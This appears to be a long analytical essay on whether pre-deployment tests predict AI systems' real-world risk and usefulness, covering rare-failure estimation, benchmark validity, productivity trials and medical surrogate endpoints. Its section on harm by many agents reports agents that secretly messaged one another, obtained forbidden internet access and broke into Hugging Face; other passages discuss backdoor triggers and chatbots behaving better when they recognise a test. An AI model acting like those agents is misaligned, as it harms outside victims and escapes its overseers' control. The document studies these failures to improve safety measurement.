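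To avoid generating so many replies, Angell and colleagues steered each system's internal activity towards harmful answers. They sampled replies *x* from the steered version and multiplied each harmful one by

$$\frac{p_{\text{original}}(x)}{p_{\text{steered}}(x)},$$

the ratio of the probabilities that the two versions give to that reply. They also mixed the two versions, so that any reply the original system could give remained possible. Estimates from 1,000 replies mostly agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary ones, and across their experiments the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

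This agreement also covers only the less rare failures. If 10,000 ordinary replies contain no harmful one, the rule of three excludes only rates above 3 in 10,000. Angell and colleagues estimate one rate at 5 in a trillion, and the comparison can't show whether that is right or a million times too low. The method needs access to the system's internals, and the researchers used it only on single replies from systems that don't reason before answering.

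Even an accurate estimate for one request may be of little use for predicting the risk from another. Angell and colleagues had another AI system, Grok-3, reword each request 25 times without trying to trick the chatbot. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the system Phi-4 had an estimated probability of answering harmfully of about 1 in a million, compared with 19% for the most dangerous rewording.

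The researchers found that estimates for many requests together were more useful. They put 30% of the 7,725 reworded requests in an evaluation set and used it to predict how likely the worst of the remaining requests was to exceed various levels of risk. The predictions were close. However, the researchers divided the requests at random, so nearly every original question must have had rewordings in both sets. The test therefore supports predictions about new wordings of familiar questions, but users will also ask new questions.

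### Extrapolating from the worst cases

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict the worst request in a large deployment from a much smaller test. They used each request's "elicitation probability", the chance that it produces the bad behaviour. Even if every reply in a test is harmless, some requests were more likely to produce the bad behaviour than others, and the highest probabilities may show how the risk grows with the number of requests.

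Let *Q(n)* be the elicitation probability that only one request in *n* reaches or exceeds. Jones and colleagues assume that for large *n*

$$-\ln Q(n)=C\,n^{-k},$$

where *C* and *k* are constants they fit to the ten most dangerous requests in the test. Suppose that one request in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10<sup>−8</sup>, and one in 1,000 has at least 10<sup>−4</sup>. The exponent has halved, from 8 to 4, for a tenfold increase in *n*. If it keeps halving, one request in 10,000 will have a probability of at least 10<sup>−2</sup>, and one in 100,000 at least 10<sup>−1</sup>, or 10%.

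The assumption comes from extreme value theory, a branch of statistics about the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values follow one of three patterns as the sample grows, and Jones and colleagues assume one of them, the Gumbel.

One test of this forecasting method used requests to 2024 Claude systems for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Samples of 100 to 1,000 requests were used to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more than a factor of ten. The forecasts were too low only 34% of the time, so they more often overestimated the risk, which is the safer kind of error.

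Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence, which takes much less compute than sampling replies but misses other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled whole replies and counted those containing a telling keyword. The average error fell to about a factor of 1.5. That test covered only 10,000 requests and excluded any substance for which at least one request in a sample of 100 succeeded at least half the time.

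The comparison method shows how badly an extrapolation from the same data can go wrong. It fitted a bell curve to the scores of all the requests in the test, whereas the main method used only the ten highest scores. Jones and colleagues used both to predict how often a request would have a high chance of producing a telling keyword, with "high" set between 10% and 90% depending on the test. The main method's predictions were off by an average factor of about 6 or 7, and the bell curve's by about 2,000 to 11,000. Most requests lie in the middle of the curve, so they largely determine its shape, even though they may reveal little about the extremes.

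Looking only at the extremes helps, but doesn't show which curve to use. The ten most dangerous requests out of 1,000 cover only the range from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. In the invented example, the exponent fell from 8 to 4 over that range. It may be halving or falling by 4 with each tenfold step. Between those two points, the probabilities from the two rules differ by a factor of at most about 2.2, which would be hard to notice in ten noisy values. But for the 1-in-10,000 request, the first rule gives a 1% chance of failure and the second gives 100%.

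No choice of curve helps if the rare failure has a separate cause. Suppose 1 request in 50,000 contains a phrase that triggers a backdoor. A test of 1,000 requests has a 98% chance of containing no such phrase, while a deployment of 100,000 requests has an 86% chance of containing at least one. Ordinary requests would fit the curve equally well with or without the backdoor, so their good fit is not what Mayo calls a severe test of the claim that there is no backdoor.

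Wu and Hilton also tried extrapolating from a model's internal activity, which doesn't require finding an example of the failure. Their better method splits each record of activity into two parts and combines every first part with every second part. This turns a few tens of thousands of real records into billions of artificial ones, some of which may produce the rare output. The method was less accurate than importance sampling but much better than another method based on a bell curve, which barely beat giving the same answer for every output.

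The recombination is valid only if the two parts are independent. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) explains that the method guarantees only that they are uncorrelated, and that this can bias the estimate. Two quantities can be uncorrelated overall and still reach their extremes together. If each is extreme once in 10,000 cases and they are independent, both will be extreme once in 100 million cases. If the same unusual requests cause both extremes, they could coincide as often as once in 10,000 cases.

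Jones and colleagues' results justify using their method as an early warning when test requests resemble real ones. But they tested it only on deployments up to 1,000 times as large as the test, and going from a million requests to several billion would be a larger increase. They also gave no uncertainty range with their forecasts. Their test and deployment requests came from the same source, whereas people who want to misuse a chatbot will change their requests when the first ones fail.

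### Harm that takes many agents

All of these methods estimate how often a single request or reply goes wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI was running agents on very difficult hacking problems with reduced safeguards. It intended to keep the agents offline and separate from one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they found a way to leave one another messages in shared company software, gained internet access and, over several days, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI systems and data. An unreleased research system was responsible for most of the attack.

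*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on the incident for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and about 700 took part in the attack, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

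A rate per agent or per reply can't describe this, because the agents affected one another. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaving a note for the others. If the others ignore notes, the developer should expect about one agent to misbehave. Now suppose that half of the agents join in once they find a note. The chance that at least one agent leaves a note is

$$1-0.999^{1200}\approx 70\%,$$

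and about 600 agents will then take part. The expected number of misbehaving agents is therefore about 420. If the developer tested the agents one at a time, it would find the same rate of 1 in 1,000 in both cases.

In the rule of three, *n* should also be the number of evaluations rather than the number of agents, because agents that share a message board are not independent. A group of 1,200 such agents counts as closer to one trial than to 1,200. A developer that has run 100 such evaluations without a break-in can conclude only that the chance of one in the next evaluation is below about 3%. Few developers will have run enough evaluations to estimate this rate precisely.

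Averages over tasks would also have been misleading. Of the test's 898 problems, 198 had never been solved by OpenAI's systems before the incident, and these made up 93% of the problems that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved problem was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. On a sample of mostly solvable tasks, the agents could have looked quite safe.

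This is relevant to coding agents that share software and work for days, but it doesn't give a failure rate for ordinary ChatGPT use, where conversations are separate and OpenAI applies more safeguards. When OpenAI replays coding tasks with simulated tools, each agent presumably works alone, so a note left by one can't influence another.

A developer could estimate this kind of risk in stages:

$$P(\text{break-in})=P(\text{note})\times P(\text{others join}\mid\text{note})\times P(\text{break-in}\mid\text{others join}).$$

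Each stage is more common than the whole sequence, so it is easier to measure. To estimate the rate of the second stage, the developer could plant a note in a securely isolated test and see how many agents respond, just as it could plant hidden instructions in test emails. Multiplying the stages' rates would cover only this route to a break-in, and agents might find another.

OpenAI had evidence about the first stage before the attack. An internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who led the response to a security incident in early July didn't know the board existed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs. Using monitors it had improved with hindsight, OpenAI later found that unauthorised communication between agents had increased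 during one of the research system's training runs. OpenAI couldn't have estimated the likelihood of a break-in from those early notes, because nobody had measured how often a note leads to one, but the notes were a good reason to measure it.

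## Do capability scores predict what an AI system does for the people who use it?

Developers also test AI systems to predict how much they will help. If a new coding agent solves more standard test problems than its predecessor, customers are likely to expect it to save their programmers more time. But the test measures what the agent does alone, whereas the time saved is the difference between how long programmers take with the agent and how long they would have taken without it.

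Suppose a programming task takes *t* minutes by hand. A programmer spends *w* minutes instructing the agent and checking its work, which is right with probability *a*. If the work is wrong, she does the task by hand. On average she saves

$$t-\left[w+(1-a)\,t\right]=a\,t-w$$

minutes. If the agent succeeds half the time and needs 15 minutes of her attention, she saves 15 minutes on a task that would take her an hour. A colleague who knows the code well and could do the same task in 20 minutes would lose 5 minutes by using the agent. The test gives an estimate of *a*, at least for tasks like those in the test, but it gives neither *t* nor *w*.

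### Does the test measure the ability it names?

Psychologists and educational researchers distinguish two kinds of test validity. A test has criterion validity if its scores track an outcome that someone can measure directly, and construct validity if it measures the abstract ability it is meant to measure, such as reasoning. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Someone might predict that the system will also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, and can easily check by asking it some. The claim that it reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert is much harder to support, because nobody can measure reasoning directly.

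A test can have criterion validity without construct validity. A vocabulary quiz might predict how well AI systems write code because systems that do well on one task tend to do well on others. A customer may not mind, as long as the predictions remain accurate.

In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 articles that introduced benchmarks for language models, from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. About 78% of the articles defined what they were trying to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 27% relied at least partly on examples chosen because they were easy to get, which can bias a score. For instance, a mathematics exam that forbids calculators uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so success on it wouldn't predict success with larger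 numbers. Only 16% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Just over half of the articles offered some evidence of construct validity, and 31% compared their results with a more realistic setting, though such a comparison need not involve users. The review covers only conference papers up to 2024, so developers' private tests could be better or worse.

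Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 AI systems on 56 benchmarks to check whether tests of the same ability rank the systems similarly and tests of different abilities rank them differently. Reasoning tests agreed with knowledge tests about as well as with one another, so the two kinds of test may not measure separate abilities. Safety tests with the same stated aim often agreed only weakly. Desai and colleagues don't take this as proof that the tests are bad, because something like bias may have several unrelated parts.

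In one question from BBQ, a test of bias, a system reads only that Maria and John go to the gym together and must say who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A prejudiced system might answer "John", but so might an unprejudiced one that reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. A developer could therefore improve its system's reasoning, see the BBQ score rise, and wrongly predict that the system will be less prejudiced in real use.

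Philosophers disagree about what construct validity requires. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, compares three accounts. The first requires that the ability really exist inside the system and cause the scores. The second requires evidence that justifies how people use the scores. The third, which Freiesleben prefers, defines an ability by its expected relations to other abilities and to particular tasks, and then checks those relations. The third account seems sensible for anyone who wants to know what "reasoning" means when applied to a chatbot. For predicting time saved, the second is closer to what a developer needs, and applying it means measuring the outcome.

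### Code that passes tests and code that people accept

METR (2026) checked whether programmers would accept code that passes an automatic test. The test, SWE-bench Verified, gives an AI system a real problem report from an open-source project and runs prepared checks on the system's fix. METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into such projects, to review 296 fixes by five AI systems. The newest system was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI system had written each fix.

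Maintainers' decisions vary, so METR also gave them 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only about 68% of these, so METR divided each AI system's acceptance rate by 68%, which turns a rate of 34% into a score of 50%. After this adjustment, the scores based on maintainers' decisions were still about 24 percentage points below the automatic scores on average, with a standard error of 2.7 points. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI systems' fixes that passed the automatic checks.

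Some fixes were rejected only for poor style, but others broke other code or failed to solve the problem. Each AI system had a single attempt, while human programmers usually revise their code after feedback, so METR doesn't conclude that the systems were incapable of acceptable work.

If the gap were the same for every system, a developer could subtract it. METR found that the automatic scores rose faster than the maintainers' scores, by 9.6 percentage points a year. If this trend is real, a correction based on older systems would overrate newer ones. The gap itself is well established for these systems, but the trend is uncertain. Its standard error was 5.5 points, and when METR included only systems that were the best available at their release, the estimate fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

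Automatic checks can also reject good work. OpenAI points out that programmers often write them to confirm one particular change, so a different solution that works just as well can fail. METR looked for this in fixes for 27 problems and found it in only one, though the sample is small.

Acceptance by a maintainer is also an imperfect measure of usefulness. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) examines AI agents' changes meant to tidy up code without altering what it does. It reports that maintainers accepted 73.5% of these changes, including many that introduced new warnings from an automatic quality checker. Some accepted changes triggered security warnings that nobody visibly discussed.

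Reviewers may also be stricter when they know an AI system wrote the code. In a survey for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 146 people were less willing to accept a code cleanup without further explanation if AI had generated it, and 21 were more willing. The survey always asked about human code first and worded the two questions differently, so the effect of authorship is probably smaller. Still, a developer that uses acceptance as its criterion has to say who accepts the code and what they know about it.

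### Do programmers finish sooner?

Accepted code doesn't save a programmer time if she could have written it faster herself. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) report a randomised trial for METR that measured how AI tools affected the time programmers took. Sixteen programmers listed 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for five years on average, and the trial randomly allowed or barred AI tools for each task. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39% longer).

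At the time, the best AI systems could solve about 40% to 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified without help. Someone who had read only those scores would probably not have predicted a slowdown. One possible explanation for both results, based on the formula, is that people who know a project well have a small *t* but may still need a large *w* to check code against its standards.

The slowdown result is now out of date, and METR has had difficulty producing a current figure. METR (2026) describes a second trial, from August 2025, in which 57 programmers worked on more than 800 tasks. The ten who had taken part before took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 newcomers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

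METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Some programmers refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. The trial therefore missed the tasks on which AI saved the most time. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people more selective. Programmers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to report how long each task took.

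Asking people how much AI helps them is much cheaper than running a trial. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median answer was that AI made them three times as fast. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the medians were only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. The gap may arise because people use AI for things they would otherwise have skipped, such as an interactive data display that looks nice but isn't important to the project. Even the lower figures may be too high, since the programmers in the 2025 trial overestimated AI's effect on their time by about 40 percentage points. METR's staff, who knew about that result, reported the smallest gains.

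More code need not mean a proportionate increase in finished software either. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases by only 30%. One possible explanation is that AI speeds up only part of the work. If writing code made up 36% of the work behind a release, and AI made that part 2.8 times as fast while everything else took as long as before, releases would rise by

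$$\frac{1}{0.64+0.36/2.8}-1\approx 30\%.$$

Other explanations could also fit the two numbers, such as people using AI to write less important code. Whichever is right, a developer that accurately predicted the growth in coding activity, but assumed releases would grow as fast, would have been far off about releases.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

In biology, developers worry that an AI system might help people do something dangerous, so overestimating its help has different consequences. The *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025) consists of practical questions about laboratory work with viruses. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to match their specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the test. From these scores, one might expect such a system to help a beginner a great deal.

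Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tried this with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Of the 77 people with AI help, 4 (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 (6.6%) without it. Because so few people succeeded, the 95% interval for the effect of AI help is wide. It ranges from cutting the chance of success by nearly four-fifths to almost tripling it.

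Small improvements on each step are hard to detect by measuring how many people complete a whole sequence. Suppose a sequence has five independent steps and novices succeed at each 55% of the time, so that about 5.0% complete it. If AI help raises the success rate to 60% per step, 7.8% will complete it. A trial would need roughly 1,250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Hong and colleagues' trial could easily have missed a benefit of this size. The group with AI help did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, though not by enough to rule out chance.

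The trial counts against any forecast that mid-2025 systems would make most novices competent, because about 95% of the people with AI help didn't finish. It is much weaker evidence about the systems of late 2026, which are more capable and which people have had longer to learn to use. The test score can't show whether these newer systems would make most novices competent either, because a novice needs more than an answer to a question about a failed experiment. She also has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it properly and carry out the advice herself.

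### What medicine learned from surrogate endpoints

Waiting for deaths or heart attacks takes years, so medical researchers often measure something quicker in their place, called a surrogate endpoint. For example, doctors knew that people who had frequent irregular heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die, so many prescribed drugs that suppressed the irregular beats, hoping to save lives.

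The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats also prevent deaths. Its investigators first checked that a drug suppressed each patient's irregular beats, then randomly assigned patients to the drug or a placebo. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt et al., 1991) reports that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on two of the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. The drugs improved the surrogate measure, irregular beats, but more than doubled the death rate.

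Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, set out a condition that would exclude such a surprise. Let *Z* be the treatment, *S* the surrogate and *T* the true outcome. Besides being related to the outcome, the surrogate has to satisfy

$$P(T\mid S,Z)=P(T\mid S).$$

In other words, once the surrogate's value is known, knowing which treatment the patient received doesn't help predict the outcome. The treatment's whole effect on the outcome must then show up in the surrogate. It did not in CAST, because suppressing irregular beats would have reduced deaths if deaths had depended only on those beats.

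The condition is hard to confirm. A trial may find no remaining effect of the treatment just because it is too small, and one treatment can meet the condition when the next does not. Statisticians therefore began to compare results across many trials. Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000), in *The Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Meta-Analyses of Randomized Experiments*, distinguished two relations that people easily confuse. Across patients, those with a better surrogate may live longer. Across trials, treatments that improve the surrogate more may also prolong life more. To study the relation across trials, one can fit a line such as

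$$\beta_i=\gamma_0+\gamma_1\alpha_i+\varepsilon_i,$$

where α<sub>i</sub> is the effect of the treatment in trial *i* on the surrogate, β<sub>i</sub> is its effect on the true outcome, γ<sub>0</sub> and γ<sub>1</sub> describe the line, and ε<sub>i</sub> is what the line leaves unexplained. A doctor who wants to know a patient's prospects can use the relation across patients. Someone deciding whether to approve a new drug needs the relation across trials.

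Some surrogates do well by this standard. Sargent and colleagues (2005) combined 18 trials, with 20,898 patients, of treatment after surgery for colon cancer. The treatments' effects on survival without a recurrence closely matched their effects on overall survival. That gives doctors a good reason to use survival without a recurrence, which can be measured earlier, to judge similar treatments, though the relation might not hold for a drug that works in a new way.

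### What happens when a developer raises the score?

A test score is a surrogate for usefulness, and whatever the developer did to change the score corresponds to a treatment. Suppose a programmer would need an hour to do each task by hand, and four existing coding agents each require 15 minutes of her attention per task. The developer of a fifth agent then raises its success rate by having it write longer and more elaborate code, so she needs 30 minutes to instruct the agent and check its work.

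| Agent | Success rate | Programmer's attention | Time saved per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30% | 15 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Second | 40% | 15 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Third | 50% | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Fourth | 60% | 15 minutes | 21 minutes |
| Fifth | 70% | 30 minutes | 12 minutes |

Across the first four agents, the score predicts the time saved perfectly, and on that pattern an agent scoring 70% would save 27 minutes. The fifth agent saves 12 minutes, less than the fourth. The score fails Prentice's condition because the time saved also depends on how the developer raised the score. A developer could also train an agent on problems very similar to those in the test, which would raise the score without improving the success rate on customers' tasks.

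Merali's experiments come closest to clinical trials, because they assigned AI systems to people at random. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024), 300 professional translators completed 1,800 tasks with one of 13 systems or with none. With each tenfold increase in training compute, the translators worked 12.3% faster and their grades rose by 0.18 standard deviations. Less skilled translators gained four times as much as the others, so the value of an improvement can depend heavily on who uses the system.

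A later experiment gave a more mixed result. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) assigned 13 systems to more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Each year of progress in the systems reduced the time per task by about 8%. The quality of the systems' unaided work rose steadily with compute, but the quality of people's work with the systems did not. Forecasting the quality of people's work from the systems' unaided work would therefore have wrongly predicted an improvement.

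Merali's explanation is that people stop once the work is good enough. The pay may have encouraged this, because participants earned the same bonus for a grade of 5, 6 or 7 out of 7. Where an employer rewards excellent work, better systems might well lead to better results. The gains were much smaller on tasks that required several steps with outside tools ($0.34 a minute in extra earnings) than on analytical tasks ($1.58). However, participants had only a chat interface with few tools, so this may underestimate what AI agents could do for them.

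Comparing 13 systems with the same control group is something like running 13 small trials. But Merali related the effects to training compute and release date, which are only stand-ins for test scores. The systems also differed in many ways, so the results can't show what would happen if a developer changed one system to raise its score.

To find out whether gains in capability scores predict gains in usefulness, a developer would need pairs of versions that differ in one training change. It would measure how much the change raised the score, randomly assign users to the two versions, and measure the difference in what those users achieved. It would then have to repeat this for many different kinds of change. Five pairs wouldn't be enough, because a correlation of 0.8 between the gains in score and in usefulness would have a 95% confidence interval of about −0.3 to 0.99. With 13 pairs, the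 interval would be about 0.45 to 0.94.

Companies with millions of users can randomly assign them to different versions of a system, and presumably some do, but no developer appears to have published a series of these comparisons with both test scores and effects on users. The line that OpenAI fitted to its older safety tests predicted only rates of misbehaviour. Evidence of effects on users is missing for new kinds of test too. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) introduces a test of teamwork and reports that AI systems of nearly equal general capability differ by up to 11 points on it. The paper acknowledges that the score still has to be checked as a predictor of how much a system adds to a team.

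The choice of outcome to measure would also need some thought. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes measuring how people's own abilities change over time, including how well they work when the AI is unavailable. A programmer using AI might save an hour a day this year but be worse at finding faults in code next year. The paper collects cases in which good test results didn't lead to good outcomes. One is a widely used hospital program for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It missed 67% of cases while raising alarms for 18% of patients, although its internal validation had looked strong. A collection of failures can't show how often tests mislead people, but these come from enough different fields that measuring outcomes directly seems worthwhile.

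### Is it enough to rank the systems?

A customer choosing between two coding agents may only need to know which will save more time, not how many minutes each will save. METR makes this point about its own study of maintainers, saying that benchmarks are informative and that people can use them to compare AI systems. If maintainers accept half of the passing fixes from every agent, scores of 80% and 60% become 40% and 30%, and the better agent still ranks first.

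This is a good defence of comparing systems whose scores are far apart. Merali's translators got faster and better as the systems grew, and it would be surprising if the strongest systems of 2026 were no more useful than those of 2023. The ranking of close competitors is less reliable. METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker on code quality than the Anthropic systems it tested, so a customer who cares about quality might prefer an agent with a slightly lower automatic score. Two systems with the same score can also behave differently on tasks outside the test, as the 100 copies of BERT did.

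Ranks don't always carry over even from one test to another. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) discusses a competition in which 149 teams built AI agents for industrial maintenance. For planning, the correlation between teams' ranks on the public test and a hidden one was 0.69 among 20 teams, which is encouraging. For carrying out the work, it was −0.13 among 13 teams, with an interval from about −0.64 to 0.45, which is too wide to show much. The paper suggests judging leaderboards by how well their rankings hold up under new conditions. This is a sensible minimum, but a hidden test still involves no users.

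A customer can't decide whether to use an agent from a ranking alone, even a perfect one. Suppose a programmer can do a task by hand in 20 minutes, and two agents each need 15 minutes of her attention per task. One succeeds 60% of the time and the other 50%. If she does the task by hand whenever the agent fails, she loses an average of 3 minutes per task with the better agent and 5 with the other, compared with using no agent.

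## What procedure would make a deployment prediction worth relying on?

A developer has to decide how much evidence it needs before acting on a forecast. Engineers and medical regulators have faced the same decision for decades, and some have written down how they make it.

### Measuring the error

Treaties, regulations or cost can prevent engineers from testing hardware in the conditions it is built for. Easterling (2001), in *Measuring the Predictive Capability of Computational Methods*, addressed this problem at Sandia National Laboratories, which works on US nuclear weapons. He argued that engineers should compare a predictive model with experiments to find out how large its errors are, and that a model that passes one test can't then stand in for nature. He writes

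$$y(x)=y^*(x)+e_x,$$

where *x* describes the object and its conditions, *y*\*(*x*) is the calculated result, *y*(*x*) is what really happens, and *e*<sub>x</sub> is the error. Experiments provide a sample of errors in conditions that someone can test, but the decision depends on the likely error in conditions that nobody can. Easterling accepts that the step from one to the other may rest on assumptions that can't be checked. The remedy may then be to rely more on testing, and to test something closer to the complete system.

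He also warns that engineers can't measure *e*<sub>x</sub> by running the same model many times with different plausible inputs, because every run shares the model's faults. A chatbot developer that varies the share of requests it assumes will be dangerous learns how much the forecast depends on that share, but not how far the forecast is from what happens in real use.

Easterling found that measuring errors well can take many experiments, even in simple cases. If past and future errors are independent and come from the same source, a developer needs 59 comparisons to be 95% confident that at least 95% of future errors will be smaller than the largest one observed. Comparing 20 kinds of misbehaviour in one release provides less evidence than 20 independent comparisons, because one fault in the simulation can affect several of them.

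In its National Academies Press chapter, the National Research Council's committee also recommends estimating a model's prediction error, with its uncertainty, and comparing it with a tolerance that depends on the use. The committee prefers this to a pass-or-fail test for any difference between prediction and observation, because a badly biased model can pass such a test when there is little data, and a model that is accurate enough for its purpose can fail when there is a lot.

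### More evidence where more depends on it

In 2018, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published V&V 40, a standard to help makers of medical devices decide how much evidence a simulation needs. *Credibility Evidence for Computational Patient Models* explains its main rule, that the evidence should be in proportion to "model risk". This risk depends on how much the simulation influences a decision, compared with other evidence, and on how bad the consequences of a wrong decision would be.

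Park and Lee (2026), in *Risk-informed credibility goals for finite element simulation of rib bone plates*, applied the standard to titanium plates that surgeons use to repair broken ribs. They simulated a standard laboratory bending test and considered two uses for the simulation. In the first, a manufacturer wants to add screw holes and would rely on the simulation alone to show that this doesn't weaken the plate. In the second, the manufacturer wants to sell plates in new curved shapes and would also bend real plates. Park and Lee rated the simulation's influence as high in the first use and medium in the second. They rated the consequence of an error as medium in both, because a failed plate can injure the patient or require another operation.

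The simulation agreed with the laboratory tests to within 5%. Park and Lee had set a limit of 10% for the curved plates, so this was close enough to count as supporting evidence for them. The simulation also predicted that the extra holes would change performance by less than 0.2%, but Park and Lee didn't bend any plates with the extra holes to check. An error of up to 5% doesn't necessarily invalidate the comparison between the two designs, since the same error may affect both. But the simulation treats the threaded holes as smooth cylinders. If this causes a small error at each hole, the total error would grow with the number of holes, and a match on plates with the existing number might not reveal it. Park and Lee acknowledge that physical tests would add useful evidence.

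The ratings are judgements, and another team might have rated the consequence as high. The standard at least requires manufacturers to state their ratings, so a regulator can dispute them. According to Mondaq (2024), a legal news site, the framework that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) built on the standard also has manufacturers assess whether their evidence is adequate, both when they plan it and after they collect it. This makes it harder to lower the requirements after a disappointing result.

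The FDA's *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023) covers simulations based on physics or other known mechanisms, so it applies to chatbots only by analogy. But its rule that the evidence for a model should be proportionate to the risk of relying on it doesn't depend on physics. A developer that uses a forecast to decide how many reviewers to hire needs less evidence than one that uses it as the only reason to let a chatbot send email. The second developer can collect more evidence or rely less on the forecast, for instance by requiring users to approve each message.

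### Adequate for which use?

The philosopher Wendy Parker argues in *Model Evaluation* (2020) that a predictive model should be judged by whether it is adequate for a particular purpose. In her view, this depends on who uses the model, by what method and in what circumstances, as well as on how well the model represents its subject. For example, a storm-surge model might be adequate for predicting dangerous floods up to 48 hours ahead when trained forecasters run it in the usual way, in a climate like today's. The same model might be inadequate if they started it from poorer weather data.

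Parker distinguishes success on one occasion from reliability in a type of use. The hypothetical developer's first match was a success on one occasion. To rely on the next forecast, the developer needs reliability and must specify the type of use.

On this view, a predictive model with large errors can be adequate if the errors reliably cancel. Suppose a test provokes a chatbot more than real users do, but the chatbot behaves better when it recognises a test. These errors may offset each other well enough for the test to predict next month's rate of misbehaviour, but the test would become inadequate if a successor recognised more tests. Compensating errors are therefore a reason to limit a prediction to uses in which the errors will still cancel.

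Parker considers the objection that her view demands too much, since it is often hard to establish that a model is adequate for a purpose. The philosopher Joel Katzav has proposed judging climate models instead by whether they reveal real possibilities. Parker replies that revealing possibilities is itself a purpose. When people can't tell whether a model is adequate for an ambitious purpose, they can ask whether it is adequate for an easier one that still interests them. If it isn't clearly adequate for any, she regards that as an unfortunate fact about what people know, not a flaw in her view.

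This is a good reply. For example, simulated deployment was adequate for discovering calculator hacking but not for estimating its rate. Discovering failures won't always be enough, though, because a developer that has promised to stay below a certain rate can't keep that promise just by knowing that a failure is possible.

Parker accepts that many purposes are too vague to test, and says that evaluators must first decide what would count as success. For example, they could replace "safe enough for email" with "fewer than 10 misdirected messages per 100,000", which can be tested.

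### A procedure for AI systems

These ideas suggest seven steps for a developer:

1. Name the deployment quantity, the limit it must stay below, and the acceptable chance of exceeding that limit.
2. List the assumptions that connect the test to that quantity.
3. Calculate how much the quantity would change if each assumption failed, alone or with others.
4. Test the assumptions that could change the decision.
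5. Record the forecast and a baseline forecast before release.
6. Measure the outcome in a way that doesn't share the test's faults.
7. State the conditions in which the forecast ceases to apply.

Steps 2 to 4 resemble the predictive assessment that Oliver and colleagues recommend for physical systems.

Suppose a developer will replace its web-search chatbot only if it is at least 95% sure that the new one will produce fewer than 10 incidents, such as lying about search results, per 100,000 replies. It uses the new chatbot to replay 1 million old conversations and finds 20 incidents, so it forecasts a rate of 2 per 100,000. Given sampling error, the true rate in the simulation could be anywhere from about 1.2 to 3.1. If the developer had replayed only 100,000 conversations and found 2 incidents, the range would have been 0.2 to 7.2. The real rate could then have been above the limit if the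 simulation underestimated it by a factor of 1.5.

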